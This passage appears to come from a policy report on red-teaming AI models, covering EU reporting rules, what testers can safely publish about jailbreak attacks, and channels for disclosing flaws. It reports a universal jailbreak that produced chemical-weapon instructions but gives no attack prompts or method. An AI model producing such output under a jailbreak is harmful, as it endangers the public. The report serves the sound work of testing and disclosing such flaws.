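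These rules would prevent many of the problems with undated and poorly described results, at least for the regulator. But the chapter doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, a number of tries or a standard format, so two companies could comply with figures that nobody can compare. Six months is also long enough for a company to release several models, so the rules on changes matter more than the deadline. The public may see much less than the AI Office, because companies only have to publish summaries, with sensitive details removed, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

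### How much testers can safely publish

A detailed report could help attackers, so Maple and colleagues withhold the exact prompts, templates, code and detailed settings of the MLCommons attacks, and share the evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This seems a good compromise, because most of the invented entry is counts, dates, versions and error rates, which don't reveal how to carry out the attack. A tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them, so that auditors can confirm they have the original test.

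The worry is more serious when publishing every setting's success rate, because a labelled list would show attackers which version to use. For dangerous subjects, researchers could publish Maple, Kumar and Tapwal's summary figures without the labels and give the full list only to the developer and auditors.

Developers may also train on published tests, which is partly why MLCommons keeps its attacks private. Signatories to the EU chapter promise not to train on independent evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which gives some protection to tests sent to a company's own servers. If the requests stay private, publishing a small random sample and letting auditors read the rest would let outsiders check some of them without exposing the whole test.

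The lack of a safe way to report dangerous findings is harder to solve. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies required researchers reporting chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks to join a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It requires no confidentiality agreement and allows researchers to publish once the timing is agreed.

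Such agreements distort the public record, because a successful attack found under one may never appear in any published rate, while the developer can still publish tests that its model passed. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose letting companies keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but allowing researchers to describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take. Companies may resist, since a written record of known weaknesses could help people who later sue them.

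In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a standard form for flaw reports that records the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. They recommend that reports of harmful outputs also include statistics on how often those outputs occur, which would bring individual reports much closer to the entry above.

In the EU chapter, signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test responsibly, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could easily qualify for the exception. The promise also appears in a passage about evaluators whom companies select and give access to, so it may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak while using the public product.
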